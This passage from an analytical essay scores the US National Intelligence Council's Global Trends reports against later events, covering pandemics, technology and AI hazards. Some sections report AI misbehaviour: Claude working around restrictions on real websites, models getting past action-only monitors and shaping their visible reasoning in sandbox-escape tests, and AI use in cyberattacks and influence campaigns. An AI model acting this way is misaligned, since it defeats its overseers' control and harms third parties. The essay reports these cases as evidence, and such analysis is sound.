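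The NIC was also too gloomy in places. The 2004 edition raised the possibility that globalization would stop. The volume of world trade in goods fell by about 5 percent in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year, though international travel took until about 2024 to recover. The worst case in the 2008 edition assumed there would be no effective vaccine, though a footnote said a breakthrough could reduce the risk. Several countries were giving people effective vaccines within a year of the first reported cases of COVID-19. The NIC was right in 2004 to put some hope in biotechnology, but wrong to take the response to SARS as a sign that international controls were getting better at containing disease.

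In 2021 the NIC was more careful about what would come next, writing that the crisis "may ultimately lead" countries to reform WHO more deeply. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States left the organization in January 2026. Because the NIC wrote "may," its forecast is consistent with both events.

### Whether the series predicted COVID-19

Those who say the NIC predicted the COVID-19 pandemic can point to a box in its 2008 report, where it named the right type of disease, the right country and a period that included 2019. Its mention of a coronavirus deserves particular credit, because the US government's pandemic plans at the time were mainly about influenza. Few general reports on world affairs were as specific.

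The NIC acknowledged that its pandemic warnings came from others. In 2004 it attributed the warning to "some experts", and in 2008 it cited experts again on bird flu. The narrator of the 2012 story says scientists had warned about the virus "repeatedly". Officials were also already preparing for a pandemic by 2008. WHO had run a network to watch for new influenza strains since 1952, and President George W. Bush had published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in November 2005 and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare. A reader of those plans would have learned little from Global Trends about whether a pandemic was coming.

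The second view is stronger. The NIC repeated a sound warning that specialists had already given, and didn't say how likely the event was. As with population and oil, its own contribution was to work out the political consequences, and it later admitted that its picture of those was incomplete.

An unoriginal warning can still be useful if it reaches people who would not otherwise hear it. A new president's advisers are more likely to read a report on world politics than a plan written by epidemiologists, and in 2012 the NIC put a pandemic at the top of its list of shocks. To show that the warning helped, a defender of the reports would need to find a stockpile, budget line or exercise that exists because somebody read Global Trends, and the NIC's 2021 account of the pandemic doesn't mention one.

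## Scoring the technology forecasts, including those about AI

The NIC drew on outside specialists for technology, as it did for pandemics. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote studies for the 2000 and 2004 editions. SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, a technology consultancy, advised on the 2008 edition and wrote *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008) for the NIC.

A technology forecast usually claims that something will work, that people will be using it by a certain year, and that it will change society in a certain way. A good engineer can judge the first claim without having any special insight into the others, so the table below scores the three separately for ten forecasts. The first three forecasts come from the text of Global Trends 2010 on ODNI's website, the next five from Global Trends 2015, and the last two from Global Trends 2025 and the SRI study. The selection and verdicts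 are our own, and we again chose claims that are easy to check.

| Claim and target year | Did it work? | Did it spread as forecast? | Did it have the forecast effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications cheap enough for most countries to join the global network (2010) | Yes | Yes. Nearly every country had joined, and about 30 percent of people were online | Partly. Many governments lost control of information, but China's kept much of it |
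| Genetic engineering drives a fourth agricultural revolution (2010) | Yes | Partly. Modified crops covered about a tenth of the world's cropland | No. Most were soybeans, maize and cotton in a few countries |
| No country matches US battlefield technology (2010) | Yes | Yes. No rival had caught up | Yes. The NIC warned that superiority would not be enough, and insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan fought with homemade bombs |
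| A "prospect" of universal wireless internet on handheld devices (2015) | Yes | Partly. A little over 40 percent of people were online by any means | No. The expected gains in efficiency faded |
| Large numbers of cheap, low-altitude satellites carrying internet traffic (2015) | Yes | No. Fewer than 1,500 satellites of all kinds were operating | No. Satellite internet reached millions of homes only in the 2020s |
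| New medical biotechnology costly and mainly for the West and the rich (2015) | Yes | Yes. Europe's first approved gene therapy cost about €1 million a patient | Partly. Drugs for cancer and arthritis improved, but biotechnology did little to reduce pollution |
| Nanotechnology "likely" to change how almost everything is designed and made (2015) | Partly | No. Its main uses were in chips, coatings and screens | No |
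| Gas hydrates, a frozen form of methane, increasingly used as fuel (2015) | Only in trials | No | No |
| Existing energy technologies inadequate to replace the traditional energy system (2025) | Yes. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap | Partly. Solar and wind supplied about 15 percent of electricity in 2024 | Yes. Fossil fuels still supplied about 80 percent of the world's energy |
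| Everyday objects connected to the internet (2025) | Yes | Partly. Cameras, cars and doorbells went online, but few food packages or pieces of furniture did | Yes. SRI warned that such objects would spread security risks |

Eight of the ten technologies worked by the target year, but only three had spread as forecast and only three had the predicted effect. Ten hand-picked claims can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that readers should trust the NIC's forecasts of whether a technology will work more than its forecasts of when it will spread, and should trust the latter at least as much as its forecasts of social effects.

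The satellite forecast failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Iridium had put 66 low-altitude communications satellites into orbit by 1998. They worked well, but few people wanted to pay for the service, and the company went bankrupt in August 1999, 16 months before the NIC published its forecast. Large fleets became affordable only after SpaceX learned to reuse its rockets. SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of its Starlink network in 2019 and had more than 8,000 in orbit by the end of 2025. The NIC was about five years early, and a buyer who had planned on its date would have lost a lot of money.

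The NIC was mostly right about handheld internet but wrong about the economic effects of information technology. In 2000 it wrote that information technology would continue to produce "significant efficiency gains" in the United States and similar gains in numerous other countries. American productivity grew quickly for about five more years and then slowed. The NIC's own Global Trends 2040 reported that labour productivity growth had fallen in most economies over two decades, despite large advances in technology.

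The nanotechnology forecast was the boldest of the ten. The NIC wrote that nanotechnology would probably change everything "from vaccines to computers to automobile tires". Its advisers were also enthusiastic. *The Global Technology Revolution*, a 2001 RAND study by Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider, said that nanotechnology, smart materials and agile manufacturing would change how people produce devices. RAND described this work as a quick foresight exercise and reported on information technology separately. If "likely" means 65 percent, the NIC's forecast has a Brier score of 0.42. By 2015 the parts of a computer chip were only tens of nanometres across, which could count in the forecast's favour, but chipmakers got there by steadily shrinking a process they had used for decades, while the NIC had singled out materials that assemble themselves.

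The NIC was right about new biotechnology treatments and less right about older ones. Manufacturers had been making hepatitis B vaccine in genetically modified yeast since the 1980s, and by 2015 more than four in five of the world's infants were getting a full course of hepatitis B vaccine. A medical technology can therefore start out as a luxury and become routine within a few decades, but the NIC's 15-year horizon covered only the period when it was expensive.

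The energy claim is harder to score than the table suggests. The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2008 that all current technologies were inadequate for replacing the traditional energy system "on the scale needed". That was right for 2025. The council also expected that new energy technologies would probably not be commercially viable and widespread by then, which was mostly wrong. By 2025, a new solar farm was the cheapest way to generate electricity in much of the world, and more than a fifth of new cars sold in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids.

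### What RAND and SRI told the NIC

RAND's second study, published in 2006 as *The Global Technology Revolution 2020*, was meant to inform Global Trends 2020. But RAND worked on the study from June 2004 to August 2005, and the NIC published Global Trends 2020 in December 2004, less than halfway through that work.

RAND's work came closer to scorable forecasts than the NIC's usually did, although RAND called it "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)". It assessed 56 possible applications of technology, separating whether each would work, whether it would spread and how widely its effects would reach. The first measure, technical feasibility, was the likelihood that an application would be possible on a commercial basis by 2020, on a five-step scale from "highly feasible" to "highly unlikely". The second, implementation feasibility, covered everything else, such as cost, market demand,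 infrastructure and regulation. For the third, RAND estimated how many of about a dozen sectors, such as food, health and defence, each application could affect.

From the 56, RAND chose 16 that it thought had the best combined prospects of being widely available, in demand and useful in several sectors. By this reference's own count, nine of them were in wide use in 2020:

- cheap solar energy
- rural wireless communications
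- portable devices for getting information anywhere
- genetically modified crops
- rapid biological tests
- hybrid vehicles
- networks of sensors in public places
- better diagnosis and surgery
- wearable computers

Three were not: cheap self-sufficient housing, engineered human tissue and quantum cryptography, which uses the physics of single particles to protect messages. The other four were partly in use or too vague to judge. For instance, RAND defined green manufacturing as processes that eliminate or "greatly reduce" waste, without saying how much reduction would count.

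Nine out of 16 is respectable for a 15-year outlook, although farmers were already growing modified crops and Toyota was already selling hybrids when RAND made the list. RAND also included self-sufficient housing among the 16 best prospects despite rating it technically "unlikely" by 2020, and the rating proved more accurate.

Hydrogen vehicles show why the separate ratings are useful. RAND thought they were technically "highly unlikely" by 2020 but that, if they worked, they would satisfy a well-documented need for a large market. Both judgments were wrong. Toyota began selling a working hydrogen car in December 2014, but only about 35,000 hydrogen vehicles were on the world's roads at the end of 2020. Drivers had few places to refuel them, and battery cars, which were not among RAND's 56 applications, improved faster. RAND also expected only a niche market for commercial drones, but by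 the end of 2020 owners had registered nearly half a million of them in the United States alone.

RAND's largest error was about China. It judged which of 29 countries would have the scientific and technical capacity to acquire each of the 16 applications by 2020. It expected the United States, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel to be able to acquire all 16, and China to be able to acquire 12. The four it excluded for China were portable information devices, sensor networks in public places, wearable computers and engineered tissue. By 2020 China had more surveillance cameras than any other country, its factories made most of the world's smartphones, and two Chinese companies were among the largest makers of wearable devices. The NIC did better in Global Trends 2020, where it wrote that China and India were well placed to become leaders in some technologies. It was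 right about China and partly right about India, which became strong in software services.

One entry in RAND's table, the "robotic scientist", bears directly on AI. RAND correctly rated it technically unlikely by 2020, although researchers in Britain reported in 2009 that a laboratory robot called Adam had formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. RAND also expected a robotic scientist to have only a niche market and to affect just one sector of society, compared with five for genetically modified insects. This seriously underestimated the consequences, because a machine that can do science can work on drugs, crops, weapons and better machines, so its effects should reach nearly every sector on RAND's list.

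SRI's narrower study for the 2008 edition picked six technologies that could affect US interests by 2025: treatments to slow ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and the internet of things (everyday objects with a network connection). Energy storage was a good choice, since battery prices fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2025, but clean coal was a poor one because very few power stations ever captured their carbon dioxide. SRI was also right about the security of connected objects. In October 2016 attackers used a network of hijacked cameras, routers and video recorders to make Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for much of a day.

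AI was not one of the six. SRI mentioned it only as a possible component of advanced robots. This view was mainstream in 2008, because most AI research had been disappointing for years and the neural network breakthrough that set off the current boom did not come until 2012. But the NIC had commissioned the study to find technologies that could surprise the United States by 2025, and AI proved to be the most important of these.

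### Short-term numbers in Global Trends 2040

Global Trends 2040's target year is still 14 years away, but the report includes several projections for 2025, which readers can already check. The National Intelligence Council took most of them from industry or other outside bodies.

| Projection for 2025 | Later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 billion connected devices, up from 10 billion in 2018 | About 21 billion | About three times too high |
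| About 4.4 billion social media users, up from 3.6 billion in 2020 | More than 5 billion accounts | Too low, though some people have several accounts |
| 60.5 percent of people using mobile internet | 58 percent at the end of 2024 | About right |
| Automation creates 97 million jobs and displaces 85 million | Nobody keeps such a count | Cannot be scored |

The errors go in both directions, so these figures show no general bias towards fast or slow change. The device count also has a problem that a resolution rule should have caught. On the same page, the NIC put the number at 10 billion in 2018 and at more than 20 billion in 2020. The total can't have doubled in two years and then stayed flat for five. The sources were probably counting different things, and the projection of 64 billion may have used a broader definition than the 21 billion that analysts count today.

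### What four editions said about AI hazards

The grid below shows what the NIC told readers about six AI hazards in 2008, 2012, 2017 and 2021. The first three columns cover each edition's summary, plus SRI's study for 2008 and one passage on warfare from 2017. In those columns, "silent" means the summary does not raise the hazard, though a later chapter might. The last column covers Global Trends 2040's chapters on economics, technology and the international system, which makes that edition look somewhat more thorough than the others. "Possible" stands for words such as "could", and "expected" for words such as "will".

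| Hazard | 2008, to 2025 | 2012, to 2030 | 2017, to about 2035 | 2021, to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Possible: care robots hurt low-paid service workers (SRI) | Possible: automation makes more low- and semi-skilled factory workers redundant | Possible: AI and automation displace workers faster than economies adjust | Likely: more jobs created than destroyed, perhaps after an initial fall |
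| Cyberattack | Expected to grow; no link to AI | Rising chance of an attack by nonstate groups; no link to AI | Expected to grow; no link to AI | "Almost certainly" more vulnerability as connections multiply; AI expected to improve cyber defences |
| Influence operations | Silent | Silent | Silent on AI | "Almost certainly" within reach of states and others; possible use of AI to tailor messages |
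| Military use | Possible: robots replace people in some military jobs (SRI) | Silent on AI | Expected: more robotic weapons. Possible: autonomous ones make it easier to start a war | Expected: strong advantages for users, and a higher risk of unintended escalation |
| Loss of human control | Silent | Silent | Silent | "Runaway AI", called low-probability; no date |
| AI speeding up its own development | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent in its section on AI |

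Job loss is the only hazard that the National Intelligence Council or its advisers linked to automation every time they discussed it. In 2012 the Council was thinking of factory workers in rich countries, and compared the effect of robots and 3D printing to that of outsourcing. By 2021 it thought automation might increasingly affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university teachers.

The last row is the most serious omission. The idea was neither new nor obscure. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a bestseller about it in 2014. The NIC did write in 2021 that the pace of technological change would probably keep increasing, but it attributed this to converging fields, competition between states, and shorter product cycles. It did not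 suggest that AI itself might do the research.

The NIC covered loss of control over AI in a single paragraph on existential risks, meaning threats that could damage life on a global scale. It listed runaway AI alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It described such events as difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but thought that identifying them in advance could provide some resilience. Including AI on this list was an advance on the earlier summaries, but the NIC did not describe what runaway AI would look like or what to watch for.

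### The grid against events in late 2026

Fewer than six of the 19 years covered by Global Trends 2040 have passed, so none of these verdicts is final. The comparison can still show whether events are running ahead of the NIC's account or behind it.

The NIC reported estimates that automation could eliminate 9 percent of existing jobs and radically change about a third within 15 to 20 years. Nothing so far contradicts this. US unemployment stayed below 5 percent throughout 2025, which is equally consistent with the NIC's view that new technology usually creates work as well as destroying it and with large losses that have not happened yet. The NIC also noted that some economists thought AI might cause continuous disruption as machines rapidly improve, so its statements allow for most outcomes.

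The NIC's account of AI has dated most on cyberattacks. In 2021 it expected AI to enhance defences and security systems, "both physical and cyber". It blamed rising vulnerability on the number of connected devices, and warned that others might tamper with the data that AI systems use. It did not describe AI carrying out attacks. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details, but the intruders needed far fewer skilled people than such a campaign once required.

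The NIC did much better on influence operations. In a box on AI-powered propaganda, it wrote that China and Russia would probably use new technology to make their campaigns more agile and harder to detect, and that propagandists could use AI to tailor messages to large audiences, predict their reactions and adjust almost in real time. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), OpenAI said that month that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished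 nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

These campaigns confirm the NIC's forecast about who would use AI and for what, but their forged documents, front organisations and fake journalists were standard methods in the Cold War. AI made these methods cheaper, and OpenAI's account describes nothing like a system that analyses an audience and adapts to it as it goes. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments come closest to what the NIC described, but they seem to have attracted little attention. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it may miss some of the most effective ones.

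Military use is also following the NIC's outline. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use drones that can stay locked on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The NIC worried most about speed. It thought that armed forces would need AI to make sense of their sensor data, and that faster decisions would probably raise the risk of "miscalculation or inadvertent escalation to full-scale war". No such war has happened, so this forecast remains open. If one did start, historians would probably disagree about whether software had caused it.

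Loss of control is the hardest row to judge because the NIC named only the extreme case. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that, during tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

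That falls far short of runaway AI, but it goes beyond the bias and discrimination that the NIC discussed in its section on the ethics of autonomy. The NIC wrote there that the opacity of AI decisions made "unexpected outcomes" more likely, a phrase that covers what happened but would also cover almost anything else. It did not describe the cases in between, in which a useful system pursues its assigned task by means that its owners had tried to rule out. Officials are more likely to meet such failures first, and can learn from them while the damage is small.

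The evidence on opacity itself is less reassuring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this check is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

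People told the models to escape in these tests, so the results show ability but are little evidence of whether a model would try to escape unprompted. They still bear on the forecast by the NIC, which described opacity as a fixed property of AI and hoped that cooperation on "transparent and clear decisionmaking processes" might improve trust. The institute's results suggest that opacity can increase as models improve. An official who took the NIC's view would expect the problem to shrink with effort and might not think to measure whether it was growing.

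### The date of general AI

The NIC did not give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity. Its timeline runs from 1970 to beyond 2050 and includes antilock brakes, spam filters and voice recognition as examples of narrow AI. The NIC wrote on the timeline that AGI's "emergence and capability are unclear".

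This was honest, and few experts would have objected in March 2021. But "unclear" has the same defect as the NIC's "if a pandemic disease emerges", because it fits any probability. The NIC could have said more without claiming to know the answer. In a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45. An official could have seen from those numbers that the researchers thought an early arrival was likely enough to justify planning for it.

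The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", now gives much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update's estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. If that happens, it will be within seven years of the publication of Global Trends 2040 and at least 12 years before its target year.

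The group had sharply shortened its timelines, and its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is a weak basis for a date, and a forecast that moves quickly in one direction can move back. But the forecast can be scored. A forecaster who gives a 35 percent chance of such a system by the end of 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.12 if it has not arrived by then and 0.42 if it has. For a forecaster who says 65 percent, the scores are reversed. The evidence also concerns AI speeding up its own development, the one hazard in the grid that the NIC never addressed.

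Even without AGI, the early pace has been faster than the NIC's account implies. The NIC wrote in 2021 that "by 2040" AI applications would benefit almost every aspect of life, citing personalised education and better software for everyday tasks as examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT 20 months later, and by October 2025 about 800 million people were using it every week, many of them for those purposes. The NIC's section on AI discusses fake video but not programs that write, although OpenAI had published its GPT-3 language model the year before. A scorer should still leave the forecast open, because it was about widespread benefit, which widespread use doesn't establish.

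The five scenarios in Global Trends 2040 leave little room for much faster technological progress. The NIC built them from three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other groups engage with the world, and what states choose to prioritise. None of these concerns how quickly technology advances. In the NIC's summary, rapid innovation helps the democracies in one scenario and makes global problems manageable in another, but no scenario depends on what AI can do. The NIC treated technology as one of the forces it could project with reasonable confidence, and saw the large uncertainties as political. By 2040, the scenarios may prove to have covered the political outcome but not AI that outperforms human experts.

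## What the NIC's own reviews found and whether the corrections worked

The NIC reviewed its earlier editions several times. The 2000 and 2008 editions included short passages on previous ones, and the NIC commissioned a study from academics before the 2012 edition. The NIC wrote that it also evaluated past editions for Global Trends 2040. The published findings don't score any edition, but they describe faults the NIC meant to correct, so readers can check whether the next editions improved.

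### The first review, in 2000

After publishing Global Trends 2010, the NIC presented it at briefings, conferences and speeches, where audiences argued with it. Global Trends 2015 described these discussions as a test of the NIC's judgments and listed the resulting changes. The NIC gave more weight to globalization, to science and technology, and to how well governments cope with businesses, charities and criminal networks. It added the United States as a force that shapes the rest of the world. It also wrote more about food, water and energy, and about how the forces affect one another.

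Arguing with an audience can expose weak reasoning, but it can't show whether a forecast will come true, and almost ten of the 13 years the edition covered were still to come. The NIC admitted only one outright miss, the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. It didn't mention the forecast that critics now quote most, that North Korea would be transformed. That forecast looked better in 2000 than it has since, because the leaders of the two Koreas had held their first summit that June.

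The NIC also listed regional projections that events had led it to revise. Two of the revisions look sensible in hindsight. It now expected at best a "cold peace" between Israel and its adversaries, and it took account of obstacles to growth in East Asia while remaining fairly optimistic about the region. Its revision for Sub-Saharan Africa made the forecast less accurate. Citing AIDS, political instability and war, it called the outlook "even more dire" than in 1997, just before the region's economies began to grow by about 5 percent a year. It also reported greater uncertainty about China's regional policies, a revision that can't be scored for accuracy.

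### What changed between 2004 and 2008

Global Trends 2025, published in 2008, includes a one-page comparison with the 2004 edition. Besides the switch to expecting a multipolar world, the main change concerned energy. In 2004 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) thought there was enough energy in the ground to meet demand and worried mostly about political trouble in the producing countries. In 2008 it treated energy scarcity as a driving force in world politics and expected oil production outside OPEC to fall behind demand.

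The 2004 view has held up better. Between 2008 and 2025, US production of oil and similar liquids rose by more than 10 million barrels a day, which covered more than half of the growth in world demand. The NIC seems to have mistaken a price spike for a lasting shortage. Oil reached a record $147 a barrel in July 2008, while the NIC was working on the report, and fell to about $50 by the end of November.

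In 2012 the NIC reversed its position again and wrote that the United States could become energy-independent. David Adesnik, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, criticized the NIC in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* for not acknowledging this second reversal. He thought the 2008 edition had been more candid about which forecasts events had overtaken. He was right, but the 2008 edition didn't explain why the NIC's view of energy had changed or say whether the NIC now thought the 2004 edition had been wrong.

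The 2008 edition also has a box on how experts in general forecast the 20th century. The NIC concluded that they often missed major events because they extended existing trends in a straight line. It drew three lessons: individual leaders matter, economic upheaval tends to bring political upheaval, and rivalry between states has caused more sharp breaks than technology has. In the same passage, it admitted that it had "oftentimes underestimated" the impact of technology. This weakens the third lesson, because forecasters who underestimate technology will also tend to rank it too low as a cause of sharp breaks.

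### The study behind the 2012 edition

The most thorough review came before Global Trends 2030. The NIC commissioned an academic study of the first four editions, asking for blind spots and biases as well as strengths, and then held a conference on how to fix the faults. It published a one-page summary in the edition itself, and another version on its blog as the National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers asked for improvements on six points:

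- The US role. Earlier editions assumed that the United States would stay at the centre of world politics, and did not explore how other powers would respond if its power declined or if Washington decisively reasserted it.
- States and other actors. The NIC had described the rise of groups other than governments without making clear how it saw the two in relation to each other.
- Speed. The NIC needed a better grasp of how fast things change.
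- Crises and discontinuities. The word "trends" in the titles suggests continuity, and the NIC lacked a framework for how trends, sudden breaks and crises are related.
- Ideology. The reviewers did not expect another fascism or communism, but they wanted more attention to smaller shifts in belief that change how people behave.
- Second- and third-order effects, meaning the consequences of consequences. They suggested looking for situations that are out of balance, and using war games or simulations to see what governments might do at a tipping point.

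The reviewers wrote that the NIC "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors: China up, Russia down". But China's power had grown faster than expected. Reading the four editions together gave the reviewers a strong impression that the NIC underestimated rates of change.

This verdict overstates how well the NIC predicted the direction of change. The NIC had itself described Russia's resurgence in 2008. Adesnik adds that in 1997 it expected power in Russia to keep moving from the central government to the provinces and to non-governmental organisations, but Vladimir Putin brought about the opposite. He also cites the forecast about North Korea. The verdict on speed fits China's economy well, but the NIC expected change in Korea and the Palestinian territories that never came. Counting the projections that had turned out too slow and too fast would have revealed this, but the reviewers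 gave only an impression, at least in the passages that the NIC published.

The reviewers also had little to check, because only Global Trends 2010 had reached its target year when the NIC commissioned the study. They judged the other three editions partway through their forecast periods.

The NIC did not name the study's authors in its acknowledgements, but it thanked Ellen Laipson, president of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, for hosting the initial workshop on the track record. According to *Change and Continuity* (Kojm 2015), an account by the NIC's chair from 2009 to 2014, Laipson had been the council's vice chair under John Gannon. Gannon ran the council from 1997 to 2001, when it published Global Trends 2015. The Stimson Center had also helped with the 2008 edition.

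The NIC chose the reviewers and decided which of their sentences to print. It did not choose Wirtz and George for their later study of biases in Global Trends 2025. The blog version of the review omits parts of the passage on speed, including its end, and marks the cuts with ellipses. Adesnik noted at the time that the full study was not available. None of this shows that anyone was lenient with the NIC, and a former insider may know best where to look.

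However, the NIC selected mainly criticism from a favourable review it had commissioned, and few organisations would print that at the front of their best-known publication. Its chairman called the review positive overall in his opening letter, but the summary consists almost entirely of complaints.

### What the NIC wrote about lessons in 2017 and 2021

Gregory Treverton was chairing the NIC when 2015 arrived, and he reviewed how Global Trends 2015 had done. In *Lessons in Thinking about the Future*, Treverton (2021) concludes that it did "pretty well" but relied too much on straight-line projection, the same fault the NIC had found in other people's forecasts in 2008. He doesn't list the hits and misses. *Rebuilding Strategic Thinking*, by Treverton and Hutchings, had earlier examined where the series was prescient and where it was not. Both men are former NIC chairmen, according to the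 University of Texas's Intelligence Studies Project, so this was another review by insiders.

In the 2017 edition's note on methods, the National Intelligence Council described several changes that match the reviewers' requests. It wrote that its past methods had "overemphasized" material power, such as economic output and military spending, and that it now also considered ideas, relationships, companies and social movements. It had teams of experts play the main countries in simulations. It also looked for possible discontinuities in every region and subject, and presented them as fictional news stories. Finally, it added the five-year outlook and reviewed the assumptions behind US policy since 1945 to see which were most likely to fail. The note does not link any of these changes to a specific failed forecast.

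The account in the 2021 edition is shorter. In the foreword, the National Intelligence Council wrote that it had evaluated previous editions "for lessons learned" but did not say what the lessons were. Its concession about COVID-19 elsewhere in the edition is more specific.

For that edition the NIC thanked 26 scholars and other experts by name for "critical inputs and reviews" of early drafts and outlines. They included David Gordon, a former NIC vice chairman, and John Ikenberry of Princeton, who had run workshops or regular meetings for the 2008, 2012 and 2021 editions. The reviewers were well qualified, but Gordon and Ikenberry had helped to shape the series they were reviewing.

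The NIC's most consistent correction was to consult more people. By 2017 it had met more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries, but greater numbers may not be enough. Treverton, who oversaw that effort, warns that experts brainstorming around a table tend towards groupthink, and recommends asking them separately and then combining their answers. The NIC relied heavily on workshops and comments on drafts, and people who have read a draft are no longer giving an independent view.

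### Testing the six corrections

If reviewers say that a report neglects non-state groups, the NIC can easily add a scenario in which such groups run the world without changing its main outlook. The table therefore separates what the NIC added from whether it changed what it told readers to expect. The verdicts are this reference's own and are based on each edition's main claims.

| Fault | What the NIC added | Did its main judgments change? | Are the later claims better? |
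|---|---|---|---|
| US role | A chapter in 2012 | Yes. In 2017 it expected doubts about the United States to embolden China and Russia | Partly |
| States and other actors | The "Nonstate World" scenario in 2012 and a broader idea of power in 2017 | Yes. It stressed networks in 2012, and the United States and China in 2021 | Yes, by 2021 |
| Speed | General statements that change is accelerating | Yes. In 2012 it expected China's economy to overtake America's before 2030 | No |
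| Crises and discontinuities | Eight "Black Swans" in 2012 and invented news stories in 2017 | Very little | No clear sign |
| Ideology | A main trend on ideas and identities in 2017 | Yes, but only in 2017 | Yes, but late |
| Second- and third-order effects | Games and simulations, and a theme of cascading challenges in 2021 | Hard to tell | Not for the pandemic |

The chapter on the United States shows that more text doesn't always make a forecast clearer. In 2012 the NIC wrote that no country would be a "hegemonic power" by 2030, but also that the United States would most likely remain "first among equals". Adesnik points out that the NIC never defined hegemony. He found that Politico reported that America would cease to be the sole superpower, while the Examiner's website ran a headline saying it would remain a superpower.

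The NIC was clearer in 2017, when it wrote that an inward-looking West and uncertainty about the United States would encourage China and Russia to check American influence. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine five years later. But the NIC had also written that Chinese and Russian aggression would "stay below the threshold of hot war". That forecast still holds if "hot war" meant a war between great powers, but it was wrong if the term includes the war in Ukraine.

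The NIC twice changed its view of how much states matter relative to other actors. In 2012 it suggested that the shift of power towards informal networks might matter more than the shift between countries. By 2021 it expected the United States and China to have the greatest influence on world affairs, and saw a growing risk of war between states. The 2021 view has proved more accurate so far. Governments started the fighting in Ukraine, although companies have also become important in war, and Ukraine's army came to depend on SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

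The correction for speed helped least. The NIC had underestimated China, so it raised its forecast for China and probably overshot. Otherwise it mostly wrote that change in general was getting faster. In 2017 it wrote that trends would converge "at an unprecedented pace", and in 2021 that new technologies would spread "faster and faster". A reader can't tell from such phrases which forecasts to speed up, and speeding up all of them would have made the Korea forecasts worse.

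Treverton suggests a more useful exercise, in which an analyst who expects a change of size X asks what it would take to get 2X or 4X. At 7 percent a year, China's economy would have grown by about 180 percent from 2000 to 2015. It grew by about 300 percent, so asking what could double the growth would have covered the outcome. Asking the same question about AI in 2021 might have led to the scenario that Global Trends 2040 lacks, in which AI advances much faster than expected.

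The NIC's lists of shocks are helpful to planners, but the NIC gave the shocks no probabilities, so adding them did not make the main outlook less confident. Outside critics saw little change. The Claremont Review of Books' *Alternative Worlds* called the 2012 edition a linear extrapolation based on the accepted wisdom of the day, like its predecessors. Horowitz and Tetlock had criticized the earlier editions in a similar way shortly before the 2012 edition came out, and Adesnik thought the new edition proved them right. The Claremont review is a little unfair to one judgement in the 2012 edition, that growth was unlikely to return to its pre-2008 rates for at least a decade. The NIC was right about this and was not simply extrapolating from the boom.

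In 2021 the NIC moved away from the reviewers' advice, writing that it had deliberately included less on near-term issues and crises. Treverton, a former NIC chairman, thought the edition really looked only five to ten years ahead. He wanted it to include "wild cards", unlikely events with large consequences, such as the United States breaking up, Russia suddenly collapsing, or somebody using a nuclear weapon in South Asia or eastern Europe.

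The NIC's forecasts improved most clearly on ideology, but too late to give much warning. In 2008 the NIC thought ideology would be strongest in the Muslim world. In 2012, even after receiving the reviewers' advice, it did not make ideology one of its four megatrends or six "game-changers". In January 2017 it forecast that populism would increase on both the right and the left, and that some leaders would use nationalism to strengthen their control. Populists have since won national elections in Mexico, Brazil and Italy, but Britain had voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump had won the US presidency before the NIC published that forecast.

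The NIC quickly adopted the reviewers' idea of using games and simulations. Texas A&M University hosted a two-day game for the 2012 edition to test theories about American power, and contractors ran simulations for the 2021 edition. One of the 2021 edition's five themes is "disequilibrium", which is close to the "looming disequilibria" that the reviewers had wanted the NIC to look for. Yet the same edition calls the pandemic's second- and third-order effects unanticipated. The games may have improved other judgments, but no one can know unless the NIC publishes what it expected before and after a game.

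Adesnik observed that specific forecasts became less common after the first edition, which also makes it harder to judge whether the later editions improved. An edition with fewer specific forecasts will contain fewer visible errors, even if its forecasting is no better.

### Lessons the NIC had to learn twice

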